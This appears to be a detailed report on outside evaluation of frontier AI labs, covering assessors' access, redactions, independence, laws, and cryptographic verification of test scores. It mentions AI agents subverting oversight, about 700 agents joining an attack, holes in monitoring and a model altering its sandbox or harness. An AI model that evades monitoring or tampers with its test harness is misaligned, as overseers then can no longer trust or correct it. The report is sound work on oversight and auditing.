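| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

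The assessors get access to material and systems that ordinary evaluators don't see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo plans to examine, in turn, the claims that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo needs training records to check the first claim and records of internal use to check the third.

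METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it studies. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR's assessment would not cover a problem that arises only in a different run.

The main complaint is that assessors still have less access than employees. Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees can see what their colleagues are discussing, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

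This restriction could keep Apollo from learning about a problem. Suppose that three of 60 researchers know about one. If Apollo interviewed ten of the 60 at random, it would have a 43% chance of reaching at least one of the three, and with 30 interviews it would have an 88% chance. If OpenAI chooses the ten, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and Apollo can't calculate it.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it could also keep out true statements that OpenAI doesn't want to confirm. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is valuable because a refusal on an important point would be informative.

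thezvi welcomes the four projects and considers the organisations good choices, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He regards that as an embedded evaluator's main function. An evaluator could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent and still not know whether managers act on the results.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who haven't been approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because assessors could have deep access to a few systems but little freedom to look elsewhere, though that would still fall short of what Altman promised.

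### Too much to read

Even with full access, a small team can look at only part of what a large company produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He adds that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure.

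The initial scan in Anthropic's search for incidents flagged 9.2 million records. Six people each reading 100 records a day, 20 days a month, would need about 64 years to read them all. Evaluators must therefore sample the records or have AI systems read them.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and six days in total after two more visits. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

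Krell's objection is strongest against a general verdict that a company is safe, because six people can't rule out problems in the places they didn't look. It is weaker when the evaluators have a narrow question, because a small team can find a serious problem without reading everything. Three people with six days on site established that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and one METR employee found holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

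### Why companies redact, and who decides

McCandlish admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot from the November assessment and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic did so because the information is commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

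The second reason has some merit. If a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, the evidence that best supports METR's conclusion is also what a rival would most want to copy. But both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one led the company to make a given redaction. A company that cared only about profit would remove the same passages and could give the same safety argument.

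A company can keep information from rivals and still share it with some other experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of an audit while giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator see the evidence. A conclusion that two teams reached separately would be more convincing than one team's, and rivals would learn nothing more.

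Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had since become more open, and the terms Anthropic has published for METR are consistent with that. Another source told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to risk, which makes such disputes hard to settle with a general rule.

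The companies have reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes they got no sensitive information in either case. METR (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, which limits how many of its staff know a company's secrets. An evaluator with access to several leading developers is an attractive target, and its security has to be good enough to protect the most valuable secret it holds.

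### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that relied on their fees would have a reason to be lenient, but METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it could survive losing any one company's cooperation. It would still lose the access and the free use of models that much of its work depends on.

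METR's record suggests that this hasn't stopped it from voicing criticism. In May 2026 it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it said that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Between those two reviews, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is encouraging, but it covers only one evaluator and one company over a few months when both were getting a lot of public attention.

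Other evaluators have closer business ties to the companies. In December 2025, Accenture agreed a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use it. Accenture later announced that it was buying Faculty, which evaluates AI models. Accenture therefore gains if customers think Claude is safe. This doesn't mean that Faculty's tests will be lenient, but readers of the results should know about the partnership. Financial auditing rules restrict what else an auditor can sell to the company it audits, to limit this kind of conflict of interest.

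According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its project consists largely of helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which thezvi compares to contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a check on the company.

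Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

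Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, because employees may not know exactly what they are allowed to say. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access, although Altman had already promised much more. All three regard the November programme as a retreat from that promise. They are in a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their view.

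### What the law adds

All the arrangements described so far are voluntary, and a company could end them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which provides for independent evaluations but is not legally enforceable. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible but also thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's own pledge, which suggests that the accord requires little.

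The EU has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer complies with the law when the developer's documents are not enough. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

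An EU evaluator therefore doesn't need the company's invitation, which removes the main weakness of the voluntary arrangements. But the power applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company only uses internally in California. The AI Office must also give reasons for its request, and it needs enough specialists to use the access. It can use this power to investigate a particular concern, whereas METR's embedded team can look around for concerns that haven't yet been identified.

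Californian legislators have proposed ways to organise private auditing. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

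Under California's SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have good reason to report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list embedded evaluators among these recipients, so an employee who tells METR or Apollo about a problem depends on the company's permission, unless another law applies.

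Courts can also force a company to hand over evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that claim, but it can't choose which employees the state may question, and it can't withhold a document just because it is commercially sensitive. A judge can still keep such documents from the public. A case like this also usually starts only after something has gone wrong.

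## Can a result be proved without revealing the model or the test?

Readers of METR's November assessment had to trust evidence they couldn't see. Cryptography can replace part of that trust when the result is a model's score on a fixed test. The developer won't share the weights because they could be stolen, and the evaluator won't share the questions because the developer might train on them, even by accident. The public wants to know that a particular model got a particular score.

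An evaluator who tests a model through an ordinary API sends the developer every question in plain text. The developer can promise not to record the questions but may still do so by mistake. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of about half of 31 models. With open-weight models, evaluators can avoid the problem by downloading the weights and running the test themselves.

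### Fingerprints published in advance

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, published before the test. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file either, unless the file is easy to guess. If a test had only ten true-or-false answers, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 1,024 possible answer sheets and find the match. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint.

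Commitments are quick to compute, even for the largest models. At two gigabytes per second, fingerprinting two terabytes of weights takes about 17 minutes. When the evaluator retires the test, it can publish the questions, and anyone can check that they match the test's fingerprint.

But a fingerprint doesn't show what kind of model the file contains, or that a score came from it. It also doesn't stop a developer from committing to many models and reporting only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a leading company that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. If the scores of 27 equally good variants had a standard deviation of ten points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

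### Hardware that signs a statement of what it ran

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which is created each time the enclave starts.

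As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the fingerprint of the next one before passing control to it. The chip signs these fingerprints, and the signed statement is called an attestation. It is informative only if people know which software the fingerprints belong to. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the public source code, get exactly the same file, and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation.

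Attackers have broken enclaves before. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that used side channels (indirect traces of a computation), malicious interrupts, and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have given up some resistance to physical attacks for speed. This matters most if the developer runs the test in its own data centre, where it has physical access to the chips.

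Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs) with such protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted and that its successor, the B100, fixes this. But according to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in the newer generation's memory too, although access controls keep other software out.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip maker

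A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Such proofs work because checking a computation can take much less computing power than repeating it.

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a matrix product can be checked with much less arithmetic than it takes to compute. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. A checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 40 checks, each with a new random column, is less than one in a trillion. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product.

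In this simple version, the checker sees the matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then answers random challenges about them. Added randomness keeps the answers from revealing the hidden values.

Whoever computes a zero-knowledge proof normally needs both the weights and the questions, so a developer that computes the proof sees the evaluator's secret questions. A commitment limits the harm by making the developer fix the weights before it sees the questions, but the developer could still train its next model on those questions.

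### One test from start to finish

Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol that combines fingerprints with an enclave. In the version below, both sides also publish their fingerprints beforehand, and the enclave checks the files against them.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and the evaluator publishes one of the questions and scoring code. Neither can now change its files after learning something about the other's. The public still has to trust the developer that these weights belong to the model people care about.
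2. One side starts the enclave, which creates a fresh pair of keys and produces an attestation covering its software and public key. Both sides check this before sending anything, so nobody can substitute software that copies their files. They have to trust the chip maker and whoever inspected the source code.
3. Each side encrypts its files so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave decrypts them and stops if their fingerprints don't match the published ones. This prevents the developer from swapping in a weaker or safer model for the test. Both sides have to trust that nobody can break into the enclave.
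4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases only the total score, which makes it hard for either side to smuggle out the other's secrets. The number of correct answers to 500 questions carries at most nine bits of information, while two terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion bits. Both sides have to trust that the sandbox has no other way out.
5. The enclave signs the score together with both fingerprints and publishes the statement in a public log. The developer can't alter the score or attach it to another model. Whoever hosts the enclave could still switch it off before a bad score appears, so the public has to trust the host not to do this. The enclave publishes its first attestation too, so an unfinished run would leave a trace, but this wouldn't identify the model.
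6. A third party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the fingerprints against the source code and the two commitments. This exposes a forged score without revealing the weights or the questions. The third party still has to trust the chip maker, and the evaluator's judgement that the questions are worth asking.

Customers also want to know whether the tested model is the one answering them. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer serves the model from an enclave as well. This enclave compares the weights with the fingerprint in the log and signs each answer, so customers could detect a switch to another version. But the developer would have to run its service from enclaves, and any further training would change the fingerprint and require a new test.

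### Trials with real models

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They used an enclave without a GPU and compressed the model to fit. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. The compressed model ran only 11% faster on similar processors outside the enclave, so most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU.

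The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a different limit on text length. Their enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The pilot used an H100 GPU but no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of public data stood in for AISI's test. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which the transfers and computing took 71 seconds.

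In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with a proprietary model and secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, among the partners. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that fits on a single H100 GPU. AVERI used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, while the Singapore institute used its own questions on harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software used in the trial, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

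Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the trial. Developers may want to hide parts of the code that runs their models, so the planned method lets hidden code call only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit this method was too much work, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

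Google therefore supplied the model, the computers and part of the checking. This arrangement protects well against accidental leaks but much less against a dishonest Google. Trask and colleagues report no scores and describe no published fingerprint of the weights, so the public can't use the trial to confirm how a particular version of Gemini performed. They give a slowdown of less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the trial.

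### What works for the largest models

Other measurements also suggest that GPU enclaves are fast enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and larger models spend a greater share of their time computing.

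The best evidence for a much larger model comes from a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, ran 6.7% slower in an enclave with eight GPUs. The slowdown was 33.4% with tools attached to record the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, so these figures need independent confirmation. Models that need several servers would require enclaves spread over many machines, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

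Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time.

Zero-knowledge proofs are far slower. The table includes results from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is about proving how a developer trained a model. The figures for two other systems, zkLLM and zkPyTorch, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

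| System | Parameters | Computation proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 1–2 billion | One pass over 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One full run of the model | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One full run on 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds |

Checking a finished proof takes only 2.36 seconds for the seven-billion-parameter model. Proving the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to 500 short questions, at 15 minutes each, would take about five days, which may be acceptable for an important result. At the same rate, proving one of AISI's network attacks, with 100 million tokens, would take 1.4 years, or 475 years with zkPyTorch. The leading models are probably much larger, so their proofs would probably take longer.

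More processors don't always speed up proving. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that another system, zkGPT, stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads on a machine with 192 cores. A single proof covering even GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, would require more than a billion equations, so *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately and links the proofs with commitments.

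*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs much less computation. The developer commits to a record of the computation, and a verifier checks a small sample of it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. However, the developer has to reveal the sampled values, and the method depends on an assumption about how models' internal values differ, which is weaker support than standard cryptography provides.

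### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed score shows that a stated computation took place, but the computation may have been a poor test. The signature is just as valid if weak elicitation made the score too low. For example, an enclave could have certified either of GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The signed statement should therefore also cover the test conditions, such as the harness and the token budget.

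Secret questions make it harder for the public to judge whether a test is good. An evaluator could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish some of them. Publishing the whole test once it is no longer used also helps, but by then the developer has already decided whether to release the model.

Tests of AI agents are harder to seal than question sets because the model needs tools, and sometimes a whole network to attack. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with these tests, because a model that altered its harness or sandbox would change the fingerprint and stop the run. But they describe the fingerprints as recording software when it loads, so a later change would show up only if the system measured the software again during the run.

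The signature also covers only one model. A company could get a valid score for the version it sells while its staff used a stronger one that nobody outside had tested. To rule out an undisclosed model, auditors would have to account for what all of the company's computers were doing. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover computing hardware as well as models.
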